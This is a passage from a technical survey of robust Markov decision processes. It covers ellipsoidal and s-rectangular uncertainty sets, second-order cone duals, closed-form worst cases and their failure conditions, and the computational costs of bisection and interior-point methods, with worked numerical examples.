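| Inventory | 500 | weighted | 440.35 | 20.69 | 21 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | plain | over 10,000 | 20.00 | over 500 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | weighted | 4,071.47 | 109.27 | 37 |
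| Cart-pole | 1,000 | plain | 9.50 | 0.18 | 53 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | weighted | 12.70 | 1.93 | 7 |
| Cart-pole | 4,000 | plain | 23.39 | 1.91 | 12 |
| Cart-pole | 4,000 | weighted | 19.96 | 2.05 | 10 |

The sorting method's speed advantage depends heavily on the problem. It is largest for the plain norm with many successors, where the linear programs are big and the sorting method involves only one receiver. It falls to a factor of about ten when each action has few successors, because the linear programs are then small and the solver probably spends much of its time setting them up. Ho and colleagues summarise the cart-pole results as a speed-up of about 10 to 20 times, although the individual ratios run from about 6 to 53.

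The exact figures deserve some caution. In the inventory problem, the number of actions and successors grows with the number of states, so doubling the states should multiply the work of the plain method by about nine. The measured time rose from 0.36 to 20 seconds, a factor of 56, so something other than the operation count, perhaps memory traffic, must account for the rest. Even so, at 1,000 states the specialised method finished in 20 seconds, while the solver had not finished after 10,000 seconds.

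## Ellipsoidal uncertainty and the inner second-order cone program

The fast methods for polytopes rely on some vertex always being a worst case. An ellipsoid of two or more dimensions has a curved boundary with no vertices, so the worst distribution changes whenever the value vector changes direction, and no finite list of candidates covers every case. However, a single quadratic inequality describes an ellipsoid, which also follows the shape of statistical error more closely than a box does.

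### Ellipsoids from data

Schnitzer and colleagues mention two origins of ellipsoidal sets. One is a second-order approximation of the log-likelihood, for which they cite Nilim and El Ghaoui. Suppose the records show $N$ transitions from state $s$ under action $a$, with observed frequencies $\hat p$ over $n$ possible successors. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a distribution $p$ is

$$\ell(p)=N\sum_i\hat p_i\log p_i ,$$

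which is largest at $p=\hat p$. One of the uncertainty sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui propose contains every distribution whose log-likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold. To approximate this region, write $d=p-\hat p$ and expand the logarithm to second order:

$$\ell(p)\approx\ell(\hat p)+N\sum_i d_i-\frac N2\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{\hat p_i}.$$

The middle term vanishes because $p$ and $\hat p$ both sum to one. What remains is a bound on a weighted sum of squares,

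$$\sum_i\frac{(p_i-\hat p_i)^2}{\hat p_i}\le t ,$$

and this inequality describes an ellipsoid. For large $N$, twice the gap between $\ell(\hat p)$ and the log-likelihood of the true distribution approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Dividing a quantile of that distribution by $N$ therefore gives $t$. For three successors and 95 per cent confidence, $t=5.99/N$. In the running example, where $\hat p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, the ellipsoid reaches the polytope's worst vertex $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ when $t=0.01/0.5+0.01/0.2=0.07$, which corresponds to about 86 observations.

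The ellipsoid is symmetric about $\hat p$, but the likelihood is not. With 86 observations, $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ and $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ both lie almost exactly on the ellipsoid's boundary. The exact likelihood statistic, with the same threshold of 5.99, is about 5.2 for the first and 8.2 for the second, so the exact region contains only the first. In general, the ellipsoid understates how far the probability of a rare successor might rise, which is unsafe when that successor is a bad one. In the extreme case, if a successor never occurred in the data, then $\hat p_i=0$ and the ellipsoid keeps its probability at zero however few observations there were.

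Iyengar derived the same ellipsoid from the relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence). Because $\log(1+x)\le x$, the divergence of $p$ from $\hat p$ is at most the weighted sum of squares, so the ellipsoid with bound $t$ lies inside the relative-entropy set with the same bound. Iyengar calls this approximation conservative, but a smaller set restricts nature, so the agent may be too optimistic. Near $\hat p$ the divergence is only about half the weighted sum of squares, which makes the ellipsoid smaller than the entropy set by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ in every direction. With three successors, a nominal confidence of 95 per cent then drops to about 78 per cent unless $t$ is doubled.

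Ellipsoids also arise from least-squares regression. Suppose a few unknown parameters $u$ determine the transition probabilities through an affine formula, $p=c+Bu$. Each visit to the state-action pair gives an observation for each successor, which is 1 if the system moved there and 0 otherwise. The mean of this observation is affine in $u$, so a regression can estimate $u$ from all the visits. Schnitzer and colleagues combine this regression with a concentration bound by Abbasi-Yadkori and coauthors to get a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat u$. Affine maps send ellipsoids to ellipsoids, so the corresponding distributions form an ellipsoid around $\hat p=c+B\hat u$. If other state-action pairs depend on the same parameters, letting nature choose $u$ separately for each pair makes the set (s,a)-rectangular but also larger.

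Both constructions fit the form

$$\mathcal P(s,a)=\{\hat p+Lz:\;\|z\|_2\le\rho\}\cap\Delta .$$

The vector $z$ ranges over a ball of radius $\rho$, and the matrix $L$ stretches and rotates that ball. The intersection with the simplex $\Delta$ removes points that are not probability distributions. For the likelihood ellipsoid, $L$ is diagonal with entries $\sqrt{\hat p_i}$, and $\rho=\sqrt t$. For the regression ellipsoid, $L$ has one column per parameter, so it can have far fewer columns than rows.

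Setting $L$ to the identity gives a Euclidean ball. Iyengar advises against it because it has no basis in statistical theory, which makes it nearly impossible to choose the radius from data. The ball allows a probability of 0.01 to change by as much as a probability of 0.5, even though the same sample determines the smaller one much more precisely. However, it is the easiest ellipsoid to calculate with, and many published algorithms assume it.

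### The cone program and its dual

Substituting $p=\hat p+Lz$ turns the inner problem into a minimisation over $z$:

$$\min_z\;\hat p^{\top}v+(L^{\top}v)^{\top}z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z\|_2\le\rho,\;\;\mathbf 1^{\top}Lz=0,\;\;\hat p+Lz\ge 0 .$$

The objective is linear, and the norm constraint has the standard form $\|Fz+g\|_2\le h^{\top}z+k$ with $F=I$, $g=0$, $h=0$, and $k=\rho$. The equation keeps the total probability at one, and the $n$ linear inequalities keep every entry non-negative. The inner problem is therefore a second-order cone program with one nonlinear constraint.

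Its dual follows the same plan as the dual of the linear program. Attach multipliers $\mu\ge 0$ to the inequalities $p\ge 0$ and a multiplier $\nu$ of either sign to the equation. For any feasible point, $\mu^{\top}p\ge 0$ and $\nu\mathbf 1^{\top}Lz=0$, so subtracting both can only lower the objective:

$$v^{\top}p\;\ge\;(v-\mu)^{\top}\hat p+(v-\mu-\nu\mathbf 1)^{\top}Lz .$$

The right-hand side still contains $z$, about which the remaining constraint says only that its length is at most $\rho$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $x^{\top}z\ge-\|x\|_2\|z\|_2$, removes it. The best bound of this kind is

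$$\max_{\mu\ge 0,\;\nu}\;(v-\mu)^{\top}\hat p-\rho\,\big\|L^{\top}(v-\mu-\nu\mathbf 1)\big\|_2 .$$

This is again a second-order cone program. Unlike a linear program, a cone program needs an extra condition to guarantee that it has the same optimal value as its dual, such as a feasible point that satisfies the norm constraint strictly. For the set above, this condition holds whenever $\rho>0$, because the nominal distribution corresponds to $z=0$ and the linear constraints do not have to hold strictly. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) also assumes strict feasibility and applies the same kind of reformulation to problems that also constrain the agent's policy.

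In the dual, the multiplier $\mu_i$ is subtracted from the value of successor $i$, and it can be positive only where the worst distribution has $p_i=0$. Nature moves probability away from high-value successors. Once $p_i$ reaches zero, subtracting $\mu_i$ removes the incentive to make it negative. As with the linear program, every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, including $\mu=0$.

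### A formula without the non-negativity constraints

Setting $\mu=0$ is equivalent to dropping the constraints $p\ge 0$, and the dual then has only the single number $\nu$ left to choose. For a Euclidean ball, the best $\nu$ is the average value $\bar v=\frac1n\sum_i v_i$, which gives

$$\hat p^{\top}v-\rho\,\|v-\bar v\mathbf 1\|_2 .$$

A direct argument shows why the average appears. The change $d=p-\hat p$ must sum to zero, so adding a constant to every value has no effect on $d^{\top}v$. Hence

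$$d^{\top}v=d^{\top}(v-\bar v\mathbf 1)\ge-\rho\,\|v-\bar v\mathbf 1\|_2 ,$$

with equality when $d$ points exactly opposite to the centred values:

$$p^{*}=\hat p-\rho\,\frac{v-\bar v\mathbf 1}{\|v-\bar v\mathbf 1\|_2}.$$

The entries of $v-\bar v\mathbf 1$ sum to zero, so $p^{*}$ sums to one as required. If all the values are equal, the penalty is zero and every distribution gives the same expected value.

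For the likelihood ellipsoid, the best $\nu$ is the nominal mean $\hat p^{\top}v$, and the norm becomes the standard deviation of the next-state value under $\hat p$. The worst case is then the nominal mean minus $\sqrt t$ standard deviations. In the running example, the standard deviation is 3.905, so $t=0.07$ gives $6.5-0.265\cdot3.905=5.467$. For the regression ellipsoid, each column of $L$ sums to zero if the entries of $c+Bu$ sum to one for every $u$. The multiplier $\nu$ then drops out, and the penalty is $\rho\|L^{\top}v\|_2$.

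Robust linear programming uses the same kind of calculation. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that a linear program whose coefficients may vary within an ellipsoid becomes a second-order cone program (also called a conic quadratic program). Requiring an inequality to hold for every coefficient vector in the ellipsoid amounts to subtracting a norm from one side.

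*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) derives a version for every $L_p$ ball, in which the penalty is the radius times $\min_\nu\|v-\nu\mathbf 1\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For an $L_1$ ball this is the radius times half the range of the values, so the ball of radius 0.2 gives $6.5-0.2\cdot5=5.5$ in the running example. Since an $L_1$ ball is a polytope, polytopic sets can also have closed forms, under the same assumption that the set does not reach the boundary of the simplex.

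Kumar and colleagues also corrected an earlier formula by Derman and coauthors, which did not require the changes to sum to zero and so used the norm of $v$ itself. In the running example with a Euclidean ball of radius $\sqrt{0.02}$, the earlier formula gives 4.92 instead of 5.5. Adding 100 to every value should raise the minimum to 105.5, but the earlier formula gives 80.8, even though every successor then has a value of at least 100. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, warn that policies from this earlier approach can be too conservative because its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative and may not sum to one.

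Centring repairs the sum but not the signs. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, therefore assume that every point of the ball whose entries sum to one also lies in the simplex. They use the same formula, with the centred norm written in an orthonormal basis. For a Euclidean ball, the lowest value that entry $i$ can take is $\hat p_i-\rho\sqrt{1-1/n}$, so the assumption holds exactly when

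$$\hat p_i\ge\rho\sqrt{1-1/n}\quad\text{for every successor } i .$$

It can hold only if $n$ counts just the successors that the nominal model allows, since any ball around a zero probability includes negative numbers. Grand-Clément and colleagues, like Kumar and colleagues, keep the probabilities of all other transitions at zero.

Grand-Clément and colleagues use a radius of 0.05. With ten successors, the condition then requires every nominal probability to be at least 0.047. Their random test problems have ten successors per action, and the smallest of the randomly drawn probabilities will usually be lower than that. The condition therefore probably fails for many state-action pairs in those problems, and the formula then gives only a lower bound for some value vectors.

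For the likelihood ellipsoid, entry $i$ can fall by at most $\sqrt{t\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}$. It therefore stays nonnegative throughout the ellipsoid exactly when successor $i$ has occurred at least $1-\hat p_i$ times the chi-squared quantile. At 95 per cent confidence, about six occurrences of each successor are enough when there are three successors, and about 17 when there are ten. Data with many rare successors will not meet this condition.

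When the condition fails, the formula minimises over a larger set, so it can only underestimate the true worst-case value. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the larger set anyway for learning without a model. This set may contain "absurd models" and produce overly cautious policies, but robust backups take about as much computation as ordinary ones. Negative entries can also stop value iteration from converging when the discount factor is close to 1.

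### Three worked cases

The radius $\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.141$ is the distance from $\hat p$ to each vertex of the hexagon in the polytopic example, since each vertex moves probability 0.1 from one successor to another and $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}=\sqrt{0.02}$. In the plane of vectors that sum to one, the ball is therefore a disc that passes through all six vertices. The disc contains the hexagon, so the minimum over the disc is never higher than the minimum over the hexagon.

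With $\hat p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $v=(10,5,0)$, the entries of $v$ average 5, so the centred values are $(5,0,-5)$, with norm $\sqrt{50}$. The penalty is $\sqrt{0.02\cdot50}=1$. The expected value under $\hat p$ is 6.5, so the minimum is $6.5-1=5.5$, attained at $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$. The disc and the hexagon give the same minimum because the vector of centred values is parallel to the line from $\hat p$ to a vertex of the hexagon.

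If the middle value rises to 6, then $v=(10,6,0)$ and the nominal expectation is 6.8. The hexagon's worst vertex remains $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$, with an expectation of 5.8. For the disc, the average value is $16/3$ and the centred values are about $(4.667,0.667,-5.333)$, with squared norm 50.667. The penalty is $\sqrt{0.02\cdot50.667}\approx1.007$ and the minimum is about 5.793. The worst distribution moves to about $(0.407,0.287,0.306)$. The second successor's probability is now also below nominal, because its value is slightly above average.

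The distribution moves noticeably, but the minimum differs from the hexagon's by only 0.007. The gap between the two minima is widest when the vector of centred values points midway between two vertices of the hexagon, as it does for $v=(10,10,0)$. The nominal expectation is then 8, the hexagon's minimum is 7 and the disc's is about 6.845. For three successors and a disc inside the simplex, the hexagon's penalty is at least $\sqrt3/2\approx0.87$ times the disc's.

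The formula fails when $\hat p=(0.5,0.45,0.05)$ and $v=(0,5,10)$. The nominal expectation is 2.75 and the centred values again have norm $\sqrt{50}$, so the formula returns $2.75-1=1.75$. But its minimiser is $(0.6,0.45,-0.05)$, which is not a probability distribution. Checking the condition above would show in advance that the formula could fail, because with three successors and this radius the condition requires every nominal probability to be at least 0.115.

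In the true worst case, the third successor has probability zero. Its change of $-0.05$ uses $0.0025$ of the squared radius and leaves $0.0175$ for the other two. If $x$ is the amount by which the second probability falls, the first must rise by $0.05+x$, so

$$(0.05+x)^2+x^2=0.0175 ,$$

which gives $x\approx0.065$. The worst distribution is about $(0.615,0.385,0)$, and the minimum is about 1.92. The closed form therefore overstates nature's damage by about a fifth, with a fall of 1 instead of 0.83.

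The dual confirms this result. Setting $\mu_3\approx5.42$ lowers the third value from 10 to about 4.58, while the other two values stay unchanged. For the values $(0,5,4.58)$, the ordinary closed form gives a mean of 2.479 minus a penalty of 0.555, which is 1.924. This is a lower bound on the expectation under any feasible distribution, and the distribution above attains it.

### Solving the Euclidean ball exactly

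The true minimum does not require a general solver. Unless the ball is large enough for nature to put all the probability on the worst successors, any optimal solution has a step size $\eta>0$ and a level $\nu$ such that

$$p_i=\max\big(0,\;\hat p_i-\eta\,\omega_i(v_i-\nu)\big),$$

where $\omega_i=1$ for the Euclidean ball and $\omega_i=\hat p_i$ for the likelihood ellipsoid. The level makes the probabilities sum to one, and the step size makes the distance from $\hat p$ equal to the radius. Conversely, any distribution of this form at that distance is optimal. If the maximum never selects zero, the result is the closed form.

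For the likelihood ellipsoid, the formula becomes $p_i=\hat p_i\max(0,1-\eta(v_i-\nu))$. A successor has zero probability exactly when its value is at least $\alpha=\nu+1/\eta$, and this cut-off is the same for all successors. Only the $k$ successors with the lowest values can therefore keep any probability, for some $k$. Iyengar turned this observation into an exact algorithm, after noting that Nilim and El Ghaoui had solved the problem only with the non-negativity constraints removed. An equivalent version has three steps:

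1. Sort the successors by value and compute, for every $k$, the sums $b=\sum\hat p_i$, $m_1=\sum\hat p_iv_i$ and $m_2=\sum\hat p_iv_i^2$ over the $k$ lowest.
2. For each $k$, find the cut-off $\alpha$ from the quadratic equation $(1+t)(\alpha b-m_1)^2=b\alpha^2-2m_1\alpha+m_2$, using the root above the $k$-th value.
3. Accept the $k$ for which $\alpha$ does not exceed the next value in the order, and set $p_i=\hat p_i(\alpha-v_i)/(\alpha b-m_1)$ for the successors that remain.

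When $k=n$, the quadratic gives $\alpha=\hat p^{\top}v+\sigma/\sqrt t$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and the closed form is exact if no value exceeds $\alpha$. In the example where the Euclidean formula failed, the likelihood ellipsoid with $t=0.07$ gives $\alpha\approx13.9$, above the highest value of 10. The third successor keeps a probability of about 0.017, and the minimum is 1.97. The likelihood ellipsoid penalizes changes to small probabilities more heavily than a Euclidean ball does, so those probabilities reach zero later.

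For the Euclidean ball, sorting by value is not enough, because successor $i$ reaches zero when $v_i=\nu+\hat p_i/\eta$. This cut-off depends on the nominal probability, so a successor with a small nominal probability can reach zero before one with a higher value. An algorithm can instead follow the worst distribution as the radius grows from zero, as the homotopy method does for a weighted $L_1$ ball. The probability of each remaining successor changes at a rate equal to the average value of the remaining successors minus its own value. When a probability reaches zero, the algorithm drops that successor, recomputes the average and continues until the distance from $\hat p$ equals the radius. A dropped successor never returns, because its value was above average when it reached zero, and dropping it lowers the average further.

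In the third worked case, the successor values average 5 at the start, and probability moves from the third successor to the first. The third successor's probability reaches zero at $(0.55,0.45,0)$, about 0.071 from the starting point, which is half the permitted radius. The remaining two values average 2.5, so probability now moves from the second successor to the first. The path reaches the full radius at $(0.615,0.385,0)$.

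The inner problem can also be solved by sorting and bisection. For a fixed step size $\eta$, the formula for $p_i$ projects the vector $\hat p-\eta v$ onto the simplex, and sorting the vector's entries gives the level $\nu$. The projection moves farther from $\hat p$ as $\eta$ grows, so bisection can narrow the range of step sizes until it is clear which successors keep positive probability. A quadratic equation then gives the exact step size.

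### Comparing the costs

The running times below are in orders of magnitude. The closed forms are exact only when their minimisers have no negative entries. Checking this takes about $n$ more operations.

| Set and method | Shared work for a new $v$ | Work per state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball, closed form | $n$ | $n$ |
| Likelihood ellipsoid, closed form | none | $n$ |
| General ellipsoid, $L$ with $k$ columns, closed form | none | $nk$ |
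| Likelihood ellipsoid, sorting | $n\log n$ | $n$ |
| Euclidean ball, following the path | none | $n$ for each successor that reaches zero, plus $n$ |
| General ellipsoid, interior-point solver | none | $n^{3.5}\log(1/\epsilon)$ |

If every state-action pair has the same possible successors, the norm in the Euclidean closed form is the same for all of them and can be computed once per backup. Each pair then needs only the inner product $\hat p^{\top}v$ and a multiplication by its own radius. This is slightly less work than for the interval set, which requires a sort.

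The interior-point figure comes from Grand-Clément and Kroer (2020), in *Scalable First-Order Methods for Robust MDPs*. They studied ellipsoids that couple the actions of a state and gave a complexity of $|A|^{3.5}|S|^{3.5}\log(1/\epsilon)$ per state for accuracy $\epsilon$. Setting the number of actions to one gives the entry in the table. An interior-point method approaches the optimum through the inside of the feasible set and inverts a matrix at every step, which accounts for most of the computation. Grand-Clément and Kroer found the approach intractable once the number of states reached the hundreds, and proposed replacing it with many projection steps that each take little computation.

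### Must a cone program be slower?

Second-order cone programs include all linear programs, so as a class they are at least as hard. This applies to the hardest problems in each class, whereas the inner problem for an ellipsoid is very small and regular, with one curved constraint. The worst-case bounds for general solvers don't favour the linear program either. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann put the $L_1$ linear program at about $n^{4.5}$ operations in 2021, compared with $n^{3.5}\log(1/\epsilon)$ for the ellipsoid. The bounds use different formulations and accuracy conventions, so they don't show that ellipsoids are faster, but they give no reason to expect ellipsoids to be slower.

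Whether a specialised method exists matters much more than the problem class. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) covers both shapes in a single lemma on efficient backups, which applies to polytopes given by inequalities or vertices and to weighted $L_p$ balls. In 2026, Ho and colleagues reported that their methods for 1-norm and 2-norm sets were several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. Their sets also couple the actions of a state, which makes the inner problem harder than the one above.

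In Iyengar's early experiments with the likelihood ellipsoid, which kept the non-negativity constraints, robust value iteration also took only a single-digit multiple of the time ordinary value iteration took, a much smaller increase than a general-purpose solver usually causes. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, the robust version took about 8.7 seconds and the ordinary version about 4.7, with nearly the same number of backups. The ratio of the two times rose from 1.4 at 400 states to 4.8 at 2,000. Sorting alone cannot explain this increase, because the logarithm of the problem size rose by only about a quarter. Iyengar described the results as preliminary and the code as unoptimised.

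The linear program has advantages over the cone program when neither set has special structure, for example when $L$ is dense and some probabilities reach zero. In that case, warm starts and vertex lists still save work for a polytope, but they have no good equivalent for an ellipsoid. The worst distribution in an ellipsoid usually moves a little at every backup, and interior-point methods gain much less from a previous solution because it lies on the boundary, while their iterates need to stay away from it.

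The linear program's minimum is also easier to represent, because it is rational whenever the data are, and exact arithmetic can compute it. The minimum over the ellipsoid generally contains a square root. For $v=(10,6,0)$, it is the irrational number $6.8-\tfrac{2}{15}\sqrt{57}$, even though the values, nominal probabilities and squared radius are all rational.

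## Uncertainty that couples the actions of a state

An (s,a)-rectangular set lets nature make the largest permitted error on every action of a state at once. This is often too pessimistic. The estimates for different actions usually come from separate samples, and these are unlikely to all be wrong by the maximum amount in the harmful direction. An s-rectangular set can limit the total error in a state instead. It is a product over states only:

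$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s\in S}\mathcal P(s),\qquad \mathcal P(s)\subseteq\Delta^{|A|}.$$

Each element of $\mathcal P(s)$ is a list with one distribution $p_a$ for every action $a$. Many of these sets give the actions a shared budget $\kappa$:

$$\mathcal P(s)=\Big\{(p_a)_{a\in A}:\;p_a\in\Delta,\;\;\sum_{a\in A}d_a(p_a,\hat p_a)\le\kappa\Big\}.$$

Here $d_a$ measures how far $p_a$ is from its nominal distribution. If $d_a$ is the $L_1$ distance, $\mathcal P(s)$ is a polytope. If $d_a$ is the squared Euclidean distance, $\mathcal P(s)$ is the intersection of a ball in the joint space of all actions' probabilities with the product of the actions' probability simplices.

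### Why the agent tosses a coin

Suppose the three successors have values $(10,5,0)$ as before. This example omits rewards and discounting, which only shift and scale the numbers. Action 1 has the nominal distribution $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and an expected value of 6.5. Action 2 has $(0.4,0.4,0.2)$ and an expected value of 6. The two actions' $L_1$ distances from their nominal distributions may add up to at most 0.2, so nature can move 0.1 of probability in total. Moving all of it from the first successor to the third under one action lowers that action's expected value by 1.

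An agent that always takes action 1 gets 5.5, because nature uses the whole budget on that action. Always taking action 2 gives 5. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the nominal average is 6.25, and the agent takes whichever action nature damages only half the time, so the worst case is $6.25-0.5=5.75$. This is better than always taking either action, even though the agent takes the apparently worse one half the time.

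Randomizing the action helps in an s-rectangular model because nature must choose the transition distributions before the action is drawn. Ho and colleagues explained in 2018 that nature sees the action before choosing the distribution in an (s,a)-rectangular model, but not in an s-rectangular one. The s-rectangular order of moves describes estimation error better, because the error doesn't react to what the agent does.

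When $\mathcal P(s)$ is closed and convex, some optimal policy is memoryless, though it may have to randomise. Without convexity, memory can help, as in the example from Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, where two actions swap their chances of reaching a good state and nature must set the unknown probability $p$ to 0 or 1. If nature may also choose any $p$ in between, it sets $p=\tfrac12$, and memory no longer helps the agent.

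Randomising has practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that a hospital may find it hard to explain why a random number generator chose a patient's treatment.

### One program per state

With coupled actions, the robust backup is a max-min over the agent's action probabilities $\pi_a$ and nature's distributions:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi\in\Delta_A}\;\min_{(p_a)\in\mathcal P(s)}\;\sum_{a}\pi_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,p_a^{\top}v\big],$$

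where $\Delta_A$ is the set of probability distributions over actions. The separate inner problems have become one joint problem, whose objective contains products of $\pi_a$ and $p_a$. It is therefore not a linear program as it stands.

Duality removes the products. Suppose $\mathcal P(s)$ is a polytope with the shared constraints $\sum_aB_ap_a\le c$. For a fixed $\pi$, nature's part is an ordinary linear program. Attach multipliers $\mu\ge0$ to the shared constraints and a multiplier $\nu_a$ to each equation $\mathbf 1^{\top}p_a=1$, as in the single-action case. The dual is a maximisation, so it merges with the agent's own maximisation:

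$$\max_{\pi\in\Delta_A,\;\mu\ge0,\;\nu}\;\sum_a\big(\pi_a r(s,a)+\nu_a\big)-c^{\top}\mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nu_a\le\gamma\,\pi_a v_i+(B_a^{\top}\mu)_i\;\text{ for all } a,i .$$

Nature's distributions no longer appear, and $\pi$ multiplies only known numbers. The backup is one linear program per state, whose solution includes the agent's action probabilities.

For an ellipsoid, write $p_a=\hat p_a+L_az$ with a single vector $z$ of length at most $\rho$ for all actions. The same steps, with multipliers $\mu_a\ge0$ for the non-negativity constraints, give

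$$\max_{\pi\in\Delta_A,\;\mu_a\ge0,\;\nu}\;\sum_a\Big[\pi_a r(s,a)+(\gamma\pi_av-\mu_a)^{\top}\hat p_a\Big]-\rho\,\Big\|\sum_aL_a^{\top}(\gamma\pi_av-\mu_a-\nu_a\mathbf 1)\Big\|_2 .$$

This is one second-order cone program per state. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used commercial solvers for the linear or conic programs, an approach that Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small problems.

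If the budget is too small for any probability to reach zero, the penalty for uncertainty has a simple form, and it shows what the shape of the set changes. In the example, the agent's worst case is

$$6.5\,\pi_1+6\,\pi_2-\max(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

for the shared $L_1$ budget of 0.2. If the squared Euclidean distances may instead add up to 0.02, it is

$$6.5\,\pi_1+6\,\pi_2-\sqrt{\pi_1^2+\pi_2^2}.$$

Always taking action 1 guarantees 5.5 under both sets. The best mixture under the ball takes action 1 with probability about 0.69 and guarantees 5.589, so randomising gains 0.089, compared with 0.25 under the polytope. With $m$ equally good actions, an even mixture divides the penalty by $m$ for the $L_1$ budget but only by $\sqrt m$ for the ball, because small errors in many actions use little of the budget when distance is squared.

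Ho and colleagues write that coupling restricts conservatism and typically improves the policy's performance. Whether it does depends on how the designer sets the budget. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with three successors, $N$ observations and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ of the next-state value. For separate likelihood ellipsoids to cover the truth together with 95 per cent confidence, each needs 99.5 per cent, and any policy then loses about $3.3\sigma/\sqrt N$. A joint ellipsoid at 95 per cent bounds the sum of the ten statistics by 31.4. With this set, an even mixture loses $1.8\sigma/\sqrt N$, but a deterministic policy loses $5.6\sigma/\sqrt N$ because nature can use the whole budget on one action, so an agent that can't randomise would do better with the separate sets.

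### The price of an interior-point solution

For the Euclidean version of the shared budget, Grand-Clément and Kroer give an interior-point bound of $|A|^{3.5}|S|^{3.5}\log(1/\epsilon)$ operations per state. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, this is about $3\times10^{10}$ operations with 100 states and 10 actions. A backup requires solving one such program for each state, or about $3\times10^{12}$ operations in total, compared with $10^5$ for an ordinary backup. At $10^{10}$ operations per second, each backup would take about five minutes. With 100 actions it would take more than eleven days, and doubling the number of states would multiply the time by about 23.

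These figures are worst-case orders of magnitude, and real solvers do much better. In *Robust ϕ-Divergence MDPs* (2022), Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann timed the solver MOSEK on sets that bound the $\chi^2$-distance, which are likelihood ellipsoids with a shared budget. Increasing the numbers of states and actions from 100 each to 300 each multiplies the number of probabilities per state by nine and the bound by more than 2,000, but the measured time rose only by a factor of 13, from 149 to 1,909 milliseconds. Even so, at 1.9 seconds per state, a backup of all 300 states takes nearly ten minutes, and value iteration may need hundreds of backups.

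### Bisection over the state's value

A faster method starts by swapping the order of the max and the min. The objective is linear in $\pi$ for fixed distributions and linear in the distributions for fixed $\pi$, and both sets are convex and compact, so the minimax theorem allows the swap. Once nature has moved, the agent can simply take the best action:

$$(Tv)(s)=\min_{(p_a)\in\mathcal P(s)}\;\max_{a}\;\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,p_a^{\top}v\big].$$

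Nature is looking for the lowest level $\theta$ at which it can hold all the actions at the same time. For a given $\theta$, the smallest part of the budget that brings action $a$ down to that level is

$$D_a(\theta)=\min_{p\in\Delta}\big\{d_a(p,\hat p_a):\;r(s,a)+\gamma\,p^{\top}v\le\theta\big\}.$$

Each $D_a(\theta)$ involves only one action. Geometrically, it is a projection of $\hat p_a$ onto the part of the simplex where the action is worth at most $\theta$. The level is within nature's reach exactly when $\sum_aD_a(\theta)\le\kappa$, which leads to the following procedure:

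1. Start with a level that is certainly too low and one that nature can certainly reach.
2. Take the midpoint $\theta$ and compute $D_a(\theta)$ separately for every action.
3. If the sum is at most $\kappa$, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. Otherwise it becomes the new lower limit.
4. Repeat until the two limits are close enough.

In the $L_1$ example, each unit of budget lowers an action's expectation by 5, so $D_1(\theta)=(6.5-\theta)/5$ and $D_2(\theta)=(6-\theta)/5$, or zero where these are negative. The budget is 0.2, and the search starts between 0 and 6.5:

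| Level tried | Needed for action 1 | Needed for action 2 | Total | New limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.250 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 1.200 | 3.250 to 6.500 |
| 4.875 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.550 | 4.875 to 6.500 |
| 5.688 | 0.163 | 0.063 | 0.225 | 5.688 to 6.500 |
| 6.094 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 | 5.688 to 6.094 |
| 5.891 | 0.122 | 0.022 | 0.144 | 5.688 to 5.891 |

For a polytope of this kind, the search can stop here and solve for the exact answer, because both functions are linear between the last two limits. Solving $(6.5-\theta)/5+(6-\theta)/5=0.2$ gives $\theta=5.75$. The 2018 algorithm of Ho and colleagues finds the exact answer in general. The homotopy method for a single action traces the worst-case value as a piecewise linear function of the budget, and inverting that function gives $D_a$. The algorithm then bisects over the breakpoints instead of the midpoints, so its running time doesn't depend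 on a tolerance. For the plain $L_1$ norm, it takes on the order of $|S||A|\log(|S||A|)$ steps per state.

The slopes determine the agent's action probabilities. Suppose allocating one more unit of budget to action $a$ lowers its value by $g_a$. The agent's expected value then falls by $\pi_a g_a$. This product must be the same for every action to which nature allocates budget, or nature would shift its budget. So $\pi_a$ is proportional to $1/g_a$ for these actions, and an action whose nominal value is below $\theta$ gets probability zero. In the example both slopes are 5, so the agent chooses each action with probability $1/2$.

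Ellipsoids need a different projection but the same outer search. For the likelihood ellipsoid, Ho and colleagues (2022) sort the successors by value, which splits the projection into $|S|+1$ small quadratic problems with explicit solutions. The method takes on the order of $|S|\log|S|$ steps. Sorting by value is not enough for a Euclidean norm with general weights, so Ho and colleagues (2026) trace a piecewise linear path of dual solutions in up to $|S|^2$ steps. The path doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the algorithm computes it once per action and reuses it throughout the bisection.

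The same paper improved the worst case for weighted $L_1$ norms by a factor of $|S|$. The costs of a whole backup, without the logarithmic factor for the tolerance, are of the following orders:

| Shared budget | All states |
|---|---|
| None (known probabilities) | $\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert^2$ |
| Weighted $L_1$ | $\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert^2\log\lvert S\rvert$ |
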